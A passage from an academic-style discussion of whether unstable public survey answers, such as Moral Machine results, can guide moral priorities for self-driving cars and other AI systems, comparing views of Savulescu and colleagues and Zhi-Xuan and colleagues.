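Savulescu and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars. They reject the preference for saving women over men because none of the three theories they consider supports it. They accept the preference for saving more lives, which has strong public support and fits two of the theories. Age is less clear. They suggest that a car might save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but that a coin toss might be better when the choice is between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

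Public opinion can be used in this way even when individuals' answers are quite unstable. Policymakers need to know roughly how many people favour each side and which considerations influence them, but not what any particular respondent would say next week. Random errors by individuals rarely reverse a large majority.

However, screening out every answer that a person later changed would mostly remove answers about hard cases. Those are often the cases on which theories disagree, where Savulescu and colleagues want the public to have the most influence. Researchers would do better to test whether the overall division of opinion stays the same across different days, orders and wordings, and to keep the question if it does. A question on which opinion is evenly divided could also pass this test, and policymakers would learn that the public has no clear view.

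Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine's results robust, partly because pictures and written descriptions produced the same pattern and no demographic group reversed any of the nine main preferences. These findings, like the Moral Machine team's own checks for order effects, support the group results but do not show that individual users had fixed preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give preferences an even smaller role. They accept a single scale of value for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost, but not for hard moral dilemmas. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects agree on. Someone's choice between two patients would then be evidence about what a fair allocation requires, and if they later changed their answer, the machine's task would not automatically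 change.

This avoids having to find one true ranking for each respondent, but people still have to judge which standards are fair, and those judgments may be unstable too. In the studies Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed, people's agreement with general moral statements was not clearly steadier over time than their verdicts on particular dilemmas. A hospital that asked the public to choose between allocation rules would therefore have the same reason to ask more than once and to let people say they cannot decide.
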